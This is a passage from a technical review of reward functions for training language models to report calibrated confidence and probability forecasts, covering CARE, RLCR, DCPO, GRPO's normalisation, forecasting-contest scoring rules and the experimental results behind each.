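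The evidence that trained models use too few distinct confidence values is much stronger. On Big-Math, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward wrote only four different values. Every possible threshold on them gave an error rate between 33.8% and 35.7%, so the model's coverage was zero even at an error tolerance of 30%. The RLCR model mostly wrote high values with one decimal, such as 0.8 or 0.9, and almost never very low ones, so its confidences clustered on a few round numbers rather than splitting between 0 and 1.

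*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests whether the reward is the cause. Before reinforcement learning, each of its three models reported confidence below 0.5 less than 5% of the time. Its remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training with equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The target confidence for an answer is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). The table shows results on eight maths test sets for Qwen3-8B trained with the same rewards from two starting points.

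| Reward | Starting point | Different values per test set | Share of the three commonest values | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Original model | 16 | 68% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| RLCR | After CalibSFT | 87 | 21% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic | Right-or-wrong model | 8 | 92% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic | After CalibSFT | 58 | 24% | 0.87 | 0.14 |

Rewards that score one answer at a time can therefore train models to report varied and better-ordered confidences. The starting point explains much of the collapse. Changing it still leaves honest probabilities with the highest expected reward, whereas CARE's diversity rewards move the optimum away from them.

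### How much coverage CARE gained

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math and on HotpotQA. They compared it with the models that Damani and colleagues released, including the separate classifier, and with their own reruns of other rewards. ORCE-SC is their adaptation of *ORCE*.

| Trained on | Method | C@5, familiar tasks | AURC, familiar tasks | C@5, other tasks | AURC, other tasks |
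|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | RLCR | 0.8% | 0.193 | 4.9% | 0.387 |
| Big-Math | RLSR | 0.0% | 0.217 | 0.0% | 0.510 |
| Big-Math | ORCE-SC | 0.0% | 0.236 | 0.0% | 0.409 |
| Big-Math | Classifier | 33.6% | 0.128 | 1.5% | 0.452 |
| Big-Math | CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 | 15.9% | 0.377 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 34.7% | 0.061 | 12.3% | 0.366 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR | 0.0% | 0.086 | 14.5% | 0.377 |
| HotpotQA | ORCE-SC | 0.0% | 0.107 | 14.9% | 0.385 |
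| HotpotQA | Classifier | 14.2% | 0.065 | 6.0% | 0.420 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 74.7% | 0.044 | 23.6% | 0.332 |

CARE beat RLCR on both measures in all four comparisons. The rise in C@5 from 0.8% to 42.4% on maths is partly due to ties, because a model that reports few distinct confidence values leaves few possible thresholds. On the Big-Math test problems, raising the tolerance from 15% to 20% made RLCR's coverage jump from 0.1% to 68.3%, while CARE's rose smoothly from 74.2% to 85.0%. AURC also improved substantially, so CARE did more than break ties. All these coverage figures use the threshold that works best on the test answers, and a user who had to choose one beforehand might do worse.

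Results with Gemma 4 E2B, averaged over two seeds, were less consistent. After HotpotQA training, C@5 on HotpotQA rose from 0 with RLCR to 58.2% with CARE, but on other tasks it fell from 7.8% to 5.0%. After maths training, C@5 on maths was only 0.7% with CARE, although coverage at 10% tolerance rose from 0 to 37.7%.

### Reading the reruns

RLSR had a better AURC than RLCR in all four comparisons in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, but a worse one in all four in the rerun. The original work trained a small set of added weights under every reward, while the rerun trained all the model's weights with RLSR and compared the result with the released RLCR models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute RLSR's weakness to its use of ranks alone, which gives sparser feedback than distances.

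Another possibility is that the rerun came closer to the extreme reports that RLSR favours under individual credit. On the Big-Math test problems, RLSR's coverage was zero at a tolerance of 15% and 83.7% at 20%. Many answers tied at the highest reported probability would produce this jump, but a collapse for other reasons could too.

ORCE-SC does not fully test the method of Li and colleagues either, because it adds a rank-correlation reward to joint GRPO training instead of keeping the answer fixed. Its accuracy on maths was 75.0%, the highest of any method in the comparison. It ranked answers poorly, but separate training might have produced a different ranking.

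### Which parts of CARE matter

The next table shows results from the maths experiment when one part of CARE is changed at a time. A rolling buffer adds answers from earlier updates to the pool.

| Version | C@5, maths | AURC, maths | C@5, other tasks | AURC, other tasks | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE, pool of 384 | 42.4% | 0.125 | 15.9% | 0.377 | 53.6% |
| No Brier term | 40.3% | 0.121 | 16.1% | 0.369 | 56.5% |
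| Zero tolerance only | 33.1% | 0.127 | 14.4% | 0.368 | 53.7% |
| No coverage reward | 16.3% | 0.193 | 4.6% | 0.415 | 55.7% |
| No uniqueness reward | 30.2% | 0.132 | 18.5% | 0.335 | 59.7% |
| No entropy reward | 20.1% | 0.147 | 13.7% | 0.343 | 60.2% |
| Exponent 1 | 36.1% | 0.137 | 17.1% | 0.349 | 58.8% |
| Pool of 32, one question | 0.0% | 0.199 | 0.0% | 0.463 | 46.2% |
| Pool of 2,304 | 28.7% | 0.133 | 18.2% | 0.343 | 57.5% |
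| Rolling buffer of 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.243 | 0.0% | 0.420 | 57.7% |
| Rolling buffer of 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.339 | 0.8% | 0.410 | 59.6% |

Without the coverage reward, the AURC on maths is the same as RLCR's, but C@5 is 16.3%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. Spreading out the numbers therefore raised coverage without improving the overall ranking. Adding the coverage reward improved both.

Removing the Brier term did little harm, even though the coverage reward then favours only confidences of 0 and 1. The diversity rewards may have been enough to keep the confidences apart. Rodriguez and Rohrbach kept the Brier term partly because it might stabilise early training. Over the first 50 updates, it contributed about twice as much as the coverage rewards to the advantages, the quantities that scale GRPO's updates. After that, the two contributed almost equally.

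Removing either diversity reward raised accuracy on other tasks by at least six percentage points and improved the AURC on them. The full version is therefore the best choice for C@5 on maths, but not for every purpose. Most of these comparisons have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A pool of 32 rollouts contains only one question, so its cut-off is noisy and doesn't compare easy questions with hard ones. The large buffers also failed, probably because their cut-offs came from older versions of the policy, as the paper suggests. RLSR was less sensitive to pool size on familiar tasks. In its original experiments, shrinking the pool from 1,536 to 512 raised AURC from 0.44 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 0.41 to 0.48 on other tasks.

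### Calibration after a correction

Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that CARE's confidences need not match probabilities, and they report ECE and squared gaps only after recalibrating every method. The recalibration multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by a positive number and adds a second number, which preserves the order of the confidences. They fitted both numbers on 1,000 labelled maths examples or 500 from HotpotQA.

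| Trained on | Method | AUC, familiar | Squared gap, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUC, other | Squared gap, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | RLCR | 0.68 | 0.166 | 0.087 | 0.62 | 0.278 | 0.257 |
| Big-Math | CARE | 0.84 | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.233 | 0.221 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.79 | 0.098 | 0.019 | 0.68 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 0.81 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.71 | 0.269 | 0.274 |

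CARE's better ranking gives it an equal or lower squared gap in every comparison, so a user with labelled examples can turn its confidences into fairly good probabilities. These results are not evidence that the confidences the model writes are honest. On familiar tasks, CARE's ECE remained higher than RLCR's even after the correction. On maths, CARE's corrected ECE was 0.125, while Damani and colleagues measured 0.10 for RLCR without correction.

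## Rewards relative to other forecasts: tournaments and group normalisation

CARE and RLSR compare each rollout with rollouts for other questions. Whatever the reward, GRPO also compares rollouts for the same question with each other. Similar comparisons arise in contests between human forecasters, where honesty is the best strategy if each forecaster earns their own score minus the others' average, but exaggeration is often better if only the best score wins a prize. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which is harmless, but its standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make the rollouts compete for the best score.

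In most of the experiments below, a model estimates the probability of an event, such as an election result, instead of the probability that its own answer is right, so *p* here is the chance that the event happens. All the rollouts for one question share a single outcome, which causes the problem with GRPO.

### Subtracting the others' average

The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Suppose two forecasters give a probability of rain and receive Brier scores. The first believes 0.7 and the second reports 0.9. The second forecaster's score will be −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it doesn't, whatever the first one reports. Subtracting it from the first forecaster's score changes the size of their reward, but reporting 0.7 still gives them the highest expected reward, so the reward stays strictly proper.

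The payments always add up to zero, so the contest needs no outside funding, a property *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* calls self-financing. Because the total is fixed, forecasters have an incentive to be honest only if each is credited with its own payment rather than the group's total.

In a 2008 study of wagering, where forecasters bet on their own beliefs, Lambert and colleagues proved that a smooth payment rule must have this form if it meets four conditions. It must treat all forecasters alike, pay out exactly what they stake, reward honesty, and never let a change of report raise both a forecaster's own expected payment and someone else's. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) restate the theorem in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* and show that the subtraction still works when other forecasters know more.

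Multiplying a forecaster's score by a factor that depends on the other forecasters is riskier. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the other forecasters' reports determine the factor. These forecasters have some information, so they tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen. The factor averages 0.60 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best to report 0.84. If the other reports were fixed, the factor would be constant and honesty would still be best.

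### Paying only the winner

Many contests give a prize only to the forecaster with the best score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 and a rival reports 0.9. An honest report of 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises the forecaster's estimated chance of winning to 80%, because that report wins whenever the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, a report of 0.95 gets a heavy Brier penalty, but in the contest it wins nothing, the same as a narrow loss.

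*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and doing better than a rival. These forecasters typically do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their true beliefs. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

Andrew Landgraf exploited this when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote his account of how he modelled the games, modelled what his competitors would submit, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

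Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize and no element of chance can make honesty strictly best, whatever score it uses. With a fixed number of events, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a forecaster can win, but infinitely many possible reports. At least two different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, so a forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning by stating the other.

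### Honesty by lottery

Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. Each of *n* forecasters gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared gap, and wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster who wants to win now wants the highest expected score, so honesty is strictly best. For the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9, the two contests compare like this:

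| Report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

The drawback is that the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest with two forecasters and one event can favour the better one more strongly. With many events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows, provided that the events are independent and the forecasters believe they are.

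That can take a very large number of events. If every event has a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while the other always reports 0.9, the first needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning. If the higher total score won instead, about 170 events would be enough, but only if both forecasters kept reporting the same numbers, and that contest rewards exaggeration. The lotteries also need a bounded score, which rules out the unclipped logarithm.

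A training algorithm has no single prize to award, so it can use the scores directly and doesn't need a lottery. But it shouldn't turn scores into winning chances by dividing each one by the total, a mistake that Witkowski and colleagues describe. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.5 and a rival always reports 1. The forecaster has a 71% chance of winning with an honest report and a 74% chance if it reports 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster wins with either report, so its accuracy affects its chance of winning only if the event happens. Dividing by the total creates this incentive because the total depends on the outcome, so the division changes how much each outcome counts.

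### What GRPO does to a proper score

To compute its advantages, GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward. The mean includes the rollout's own reward, so a little algebra gives

own reward − group mean = (1 − 1/*G*) × (own reward − average of the others)

for a group of *G* rollouts. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's payment, reduced to 75% with four rollouts and to 97% with 32. As with the Brier reward, this factor leaves the best report unchanged. *SanSi* derives the same factor for its own reward. A related algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), leaves the rollout's own reward out of the average, so its advantage is exactly Kilgour and Gerchak's payment.

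Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains two forecasts of the same event, 0.7 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.7. Two unequal rewards always lie one standard deviation from their mean, so after the division one forecast gets +1 and the other −1.

| Outcome | Brier reward for 0.7 | Brier reward for 0.9 | Mean subtracted, 0.7 | Mean subtracted, 0.9 | After division, 0.7 | After division, 0.9 |
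|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | +0.16 | −0.16 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast does better under the Brier score and after subtracting the mean, but the exaggerated one does better after the division. This is because the large loss at 0.9 when the event doesn't happen then counts no more than the small gain when it does, and the gain is more frequent. The division has turned the reward into a tournament, so a forecast of 0.95 would beat 0.9 in the same way, and so on up to 1.

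Larger groups have the same problem when their forecasts are close together. Over a short range, any smooth reward is almost a straight line, which rises with the forecast if the event happens and falls if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the line's steepness. A rollout whose forecast is one standard deviation above the group's average therefore gets about +1 if the event happens and about −1 if it doesn't. On average it gets about 2*p* − 1, which is again 0.4 when *p* is 0.7.

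Apart from the units, this is the reward of plus or minus *c* points, with its cut-off at one half. At a forecast of 0.7, a strictly proper reward must fall 7/3 times as fast for a miss as it rises for a hit, but the division makes the two slopes equal. Brier and logarithmic rewards lead to the same advantages in a tight group.

When forecasts are more spread out, the distortion depends on the policy. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) work out an approximation for large groups in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Write σ₁ for the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ if it doesn't. Up to a constant, the expected advantage of a forecast *c* is about

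*p* · *R*₁(*c*)/σ₁ + (1 − *p*) · *R*₀(*c*)/σ₀.

The division thus changes the weights on the two outcomes. With a strictly proper reward, the best forecast now has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. The table applies this formula to the Brier score at a true probability of 0.7, using three policies that Bereket and Leskovec examined.

| Policy's forecasts | Average forecast | σ₀/σ₁ | Best forecast after division |
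|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Peaked at 0.7 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| Crowded near 1 | 0.98 | over 20 | 0.98 |

Training would at first improve the forecasts of a policy that starts with widely spread ones. As the forecasts gather around 0.7, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The forecasts then rise, which increases the imbalance. Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a positive feedback loop.

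### Dice and genes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the algorithms on an artificial problem with known probabilities. They made 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew each answer at random using its category's probability. In place of a real language model, they used a table that held, for each category, the probability of writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99. The table does no reasoning, so reasoning errors can't affect its reports, and it can represent every honest report almost exactly.

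They then trained Qwen3-4B on a biology problem, using data from experiments that turned down one gene at a time in human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Each prompt named the gene that was turned down and 15 others that marked a cell trait, and the model gave a percentage chance of a strong effect. Half the examples had a strong effect. They tested the model on genes left out of training.

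Both experiments used a logarithmic reward. *Rewarding Doubt* used PPO, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group mean and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | AUC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
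| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial problem, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category whose chance of "yes" was above one half and 0.01 for every category below, which matches the tight-group calculation. These forecasts also explain the size of the error, because categories with chances spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 come out "yes" 75% of the time on average, 0.24 less than the forecast of 0.99. The AUC is lower because categories with different chances, such as 55% and 95%, get the same forecast.

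Accuracy, which measures only whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, hardly differed between the algorithms, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

In the gene experiment, a model that was right 67% of the time and wrote only 1% or 99% would have an ECE of 0.32, close to GRPO's 0.292. However, the comparison with the other three algorithms somewhat disadvantages GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward for those three, but a late checkpoint for GRPO because they wanted to see its eventual behaviour. GRPO's validation reward had started falling early, so stopping sooner might have given a less overconfident model.

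They also ruled out clipping as a cause. PPO and GRPO both limit how much one update can change the probability of an output, which biases the update slightly. On the artificial problem, tightening this limit from 0.2 to 0.001 made almost no difference to any of the algorithms.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated similar distortions for the Brier score and expect strictly proper rewards in general to cause overconfidence, but they don't prove this formally. The tight-group argument supports their expectation, since it requires only a smooth reward that rises with the forecast when the event happens and falls as the forecast rises when it doesn't.

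### When the division should do little harm

The distortion arises only when the model is unsure of the outcome and the whole group shares that outcome. If an event is certain to happen, only one standard deviation applies, and dividing by it changes the size of the update but not the best forecast.

When a model answers questions, each rollout gives its own answer, and a group usually contains both right and wrong ones. Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0.7 earns 1.4 points more than a wrong one with the same confidence, and this gap accounts for most of the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the standard deviation is nearly the same whether any one rollout is right or wrong, so dividing by it scales the reward by nearly the same factor in both cases and leaves the best report almost unchanged.

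Small groups are less safe. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, all the answers are right in 5.8% of groups of eight, but in only about one in 90,000 groups of 32. In an all-right group, only the confidence varies, and higher confidence always gets a higher reward. The division enlarges tiny differences in confidence until they count about as much as the difference between right and wrong does in a mixed group.

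A model can also give the same uncertain answer every time. In an example from Tan and colleagues, eight rollouts all named the same production company, with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7. Such a group's answers are all right or all wrong together, as in a forecast. If answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, dividing by the group's standard deviation would favour 0.7 over the honest 0.6.

Fixing the answer before training the confidence puts every group in this position, so dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, would create a tournament on every question. *Rewarding Doubt* avoided this by using PPO.

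Some indirect evidence suggests that large mixed groups are safe. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes GRPO with the division, applied to groups of 32. If its RLCR baseline used the same formula, that model's ECE of 0.05 on familiar HotpotQA tasks makes a strong push towards 0 or 1 unlikely. Damani and colleagues avoided the question by leaving the division out.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the updates on a steady scale and gives each event little influence on the divisor. In a batch of 64 events that each have a 70% chance and get forecasts near 0.7, changing one event's outcome changes the standard deviation by about 1.5%. This would move the best forecast from 0.7 to about 0.703.

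### Training on real events

Forecasting the news has both features that make the division harmful, because the outcomes are uncertain and all rollouts for a question are scored against the same outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, and its reward was the Brier score. The questions came in chronological order, and the model saw each one only once because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes.

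With standard GRPO and four rollouts per question, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. The two runs otherwise had the same settings, so the division is the likely cause. Some events are nearly certain, so an extreme forecast can be reasonable. But in one example the model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000. In another, the forecast was 1 even though the reasoning acknowledged that something might be missing.

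Removing the division, however, caused some outputs to switch between English and Chinese or break off mid-word. Turtel and colleagues warn that updates without the division are more sensitive to outliers, though the Brier score's limited range helps. For a longer run with 100,000 additional questions generated from news by a language model, they added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. The garbled text became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme tenths.

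The next table compares forecasters on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, and its forecasts here combine seven samples. Both trained models used the larger question set.

| Forecaster | Average squared gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven samples | 0.190 | 0.062 |
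| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models are almost as well calibrated as the market but have a much larger squared gap. *AlphaBet* distinguishes a reporting gap, which is the difference between the stated probability and the one the forecaster's evidence supports, from an information gap, which comes from having less evidence than was available. A strictly proper reward acts directly only on the reporting gap. Most of the remaining difference from the market is probably an information gap, since traders could use far more than a few headlines.

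GRPO doesn't always do worse than PPO on real events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained Qwen3.6 with each algorithm and tested it on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The average squared gap was 0.179 with GRPO, 0.197 with PPO and 0.198 without training. The squared gap also reflects how much a model knows, so a model that learns to find better evidence can reduce the gap even while exaggerating. The paper's training also penalizes changes in probability that the evidence doesn't support, which may discourage exaggeration.

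### Five proper rewards without the division

Later work by some of the same researchers left the division out from the start. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They argue that the division makes the strength of the signal depend on which forecasts a group contains. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it trades forecast quality for similarity to that model.

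They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions from the news, with eight rollouts per group, and tested it on 965 others. Two of the rewards come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors reduce the reward most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near one half. The spherical reward is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of *c*² + (1 − *c*)², where *c* is the forecast probability.

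| Reward | Average squared gap | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.75 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.74 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.74 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.74 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.72 |

All five rewards improved calibration, and none pushed the forecasts to the extremes. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting 0.285 every time would give a squared gap of 0.204, and the trained models clearly did better. The logarithmic reward had a lower ECE than the Brier reward, as in *LOVEC*, but the table shows only one run for each reward. The model that wrote the most also produced about seven times as much text as the one that wrote the least.

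Beta(8,8) has the same optimum as the other rewards, so the optimum doesn't explain its higher ECE. A small misreport lowers the expected reward in proportion to the weight that the reward puts on that part of the scale. Under Beta(8,8), this weight is over a thousand times smaller at 0.1 than at 0.5. Many honest forecasts in this data are low, where the reward hardly corrects errors. In any group with similar forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation would have removed most of these differences between the rewards, along with the incentive to be honest.

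These results don't settle whether training a model to state probabilities is better than correcting its forecasts afterwards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing training with a proper scoring rule to using a separate calibrator, with the same data, model and amount of compute.

### One outcome is a noisy teacher

Removing the division restores the right optimum, but a single outcome still gives little information about a probability, so the Brier score's signal against small misreports is weak. If a model states 0.75 when the honest forecast is 0.7, it takes more than 300 such events before the average downward push on the stated probability is likely to be two standard errors from zero. More rollouts for the same event don't help with this, because they all share its outcome.

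One response is to collect more events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model on questions about past news, hiding everything published after a cut-off date and using the later outcomes as labels. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day about events that have not yet happened, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the rewards once the events have resolved.

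*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) instead changes what each forecast is scored against. The model estimates a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. The paper reports that rewarding the model on the result of each game failed, because the result was too noisy and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. Singh, Reddy and Chopra therefore scored each forecast against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also avoided training the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by training only the forecast.

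If that share is 0.7, the reward pushes a forecast of 0.75 down by the same amount every time. The new target would also make GRPO's division harmless for any given position, because the reward would no longer depend on which team wins. A seven-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

The method needs many past cases similar to the current one, which elections and product launches seldom have. Bereket and Leskovec add that training on ready-made probabilities limits a model's chance to learn distinctions finer than those in the estimates. The football results are consistent with that concern, since a simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model.

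## Rewards that match confidence to measured accuracy

GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so the fraction that are right can be used like the success rates for the football forecasts. If six of eight answers are right, the measured accuracy is 0.75, and the reward can compare each stated confidence with that number. The stated confidence that gets the highest reward depends on how the reward measures the gap and on whose accuracy it uses.

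### Absolute and squared gaps

Call the target *Z* and suppose that the reward is minus the absolute gap, −|*c* − *Z*|. Raising *c* slightly brings it closer to every possible target above it and takes it further from every target below it, at the same rate. The expected reward therefore rises for as long as *Z* is more likely to lie above *c* than below it, and it peaks at the median of *Z*. With a squared gap, the expected loss is

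*E*[(*c* − *Z*)²] = (*c* − *E*[*Z*])² + Var(*Z*),

which is lowest at the mean. This is also why the linear reward in *LOVEC* elicits the median factuality grade.

If the target is a single right-or-wrong label, its mean is the true probability *p*, but its median is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when *p* is below. A reward based on the absolute gap then has the same optimum as the reward of plus or minus *c* points. Measuring accuracy over eight attempts helps, because the median of the measured accuracy is usually near *p*. But the median is still 1 when *p* exceeds about 0.917, because the probability that all eight attempts are right, *p*⁸, is then more than one half.

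### The mixed target of DCPO

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses the absolute gap between confidence and a target in a method called Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The target for each rollout is the average of its own label (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of its group of eight rollouts. When six of the eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

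The next table gives the best report under the absolute gap, assuming all attempts at a question are independent and equally likely to be right. With a squared gap, the best report would be *p* in every cell.

| True probability | Target: own label | Target: accuracy of eight | Target: equal mix (DCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
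| 0.9 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reporting 1 becomes best at the same probability under the mixture as under plain group accuracy, because both targets are 1 only when all eight answers are right. Below that point, the mixture exaggerates some probabilities more than plain group accuracy does. A right answer always has a target of at least 0.56 and a wrong one at most 0.44, so the median target jumps from at most 0.44 to at least 0.56 as *p* rises past one half.

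The mixture is useful, though, when attempts at the same question differ in how likely they are to be right. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, a target based only on the group's accuracy hardly distinguishes the checked answers, which have a 90% chance of being right, from the unchecked ones, which have a 50% chance.

| Target | Gap | Best report if checked | Best report if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
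| Own label | Squared | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of eight | Squared | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of eight | Absolute | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Equal mix | Squared | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Equal mix | Absolute | 0.875 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Group accuracy pulls reports towards the question's average, and the absolute gap pushes them away from one half. With the numbers in this example, the two distortions happen to nearly cancel, so DCPO's best reports are close to the honest ones. But when all attempts look alike, nothing offsets the push away from one half.

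The paper's theorem that the optimal confidence matches accuracy assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the absolute gap isn't one. Tan and colleagues make the same objection to the reward. The theorem also covers only the average confidence for a question, so a model could satisfy it by reporting the question's success rate as its confidence in every answer.

The main argument for group accuracy is that a single label is a noisy target. The paper proves that, under the absolute gap, single labels make the push on the confidence vary more. In the same proof, the average push is 1 − 2*p*, whatever the stated confidence. The noise is therefore the smaller problem, because averaging over any number of labels would still leave a push towards 0 or 1. With a squared gap, the average push is zero at *c* = *p*, and a less noisy target would only speed up training.

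### Separate credit for the answer and the number

DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence for its closeness to the target, so it doesn't reinforce a deliberately wrong answer for being easy to judge. Shared credit wouldn't change the best confidence to report either, since a rollout's stated confidence doesn't enter any other rollout's target. However, DCPO divides both rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can add distortion in groups of only eight rollouts.

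The paper justifies the separation with a proof that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If right answers tend to carry higher confidence, making them more common also raises average confidence. But the proof compares that confidence with a fixed accuracy, even though making right answers more common also raises accuracy. RLCR's Brier term does not conflict with accuracy in a model that always writes 0.95. It subtracts 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one, so it also favours right answers.

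A better reason for separate credit is that RLCR gives a weak incentive on hard questions, where an honest report earns only *p*². The results fit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaler, a set of maths problems. On MATH-500, where the model is right about 90% of the time, RLCR barely reduced accuracy. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR, 41.6% with DCPO and 42.5% with right-or-wrong training.

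The table averages five maths sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, own label only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The right-or-wrong model reached 60.4% accuracy when it didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO is more accurate than RLCR but not more accurate than ordinary training. It is also slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The results for Qwen3-14B are similar. DCPO had an average ECE of 0.135 and an accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 0.140 and 59.8% for RLCR.

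RLCR has a much lower ECE than the method in the last row, although neither separates credit. When one reward trained both the answer and the number, the Brier score therefore worked better than the absolute gap with a mixed target. I would guess that very little of DCPO's success comes from the absolute gap, which a run with separate credit and a squared gap would test.

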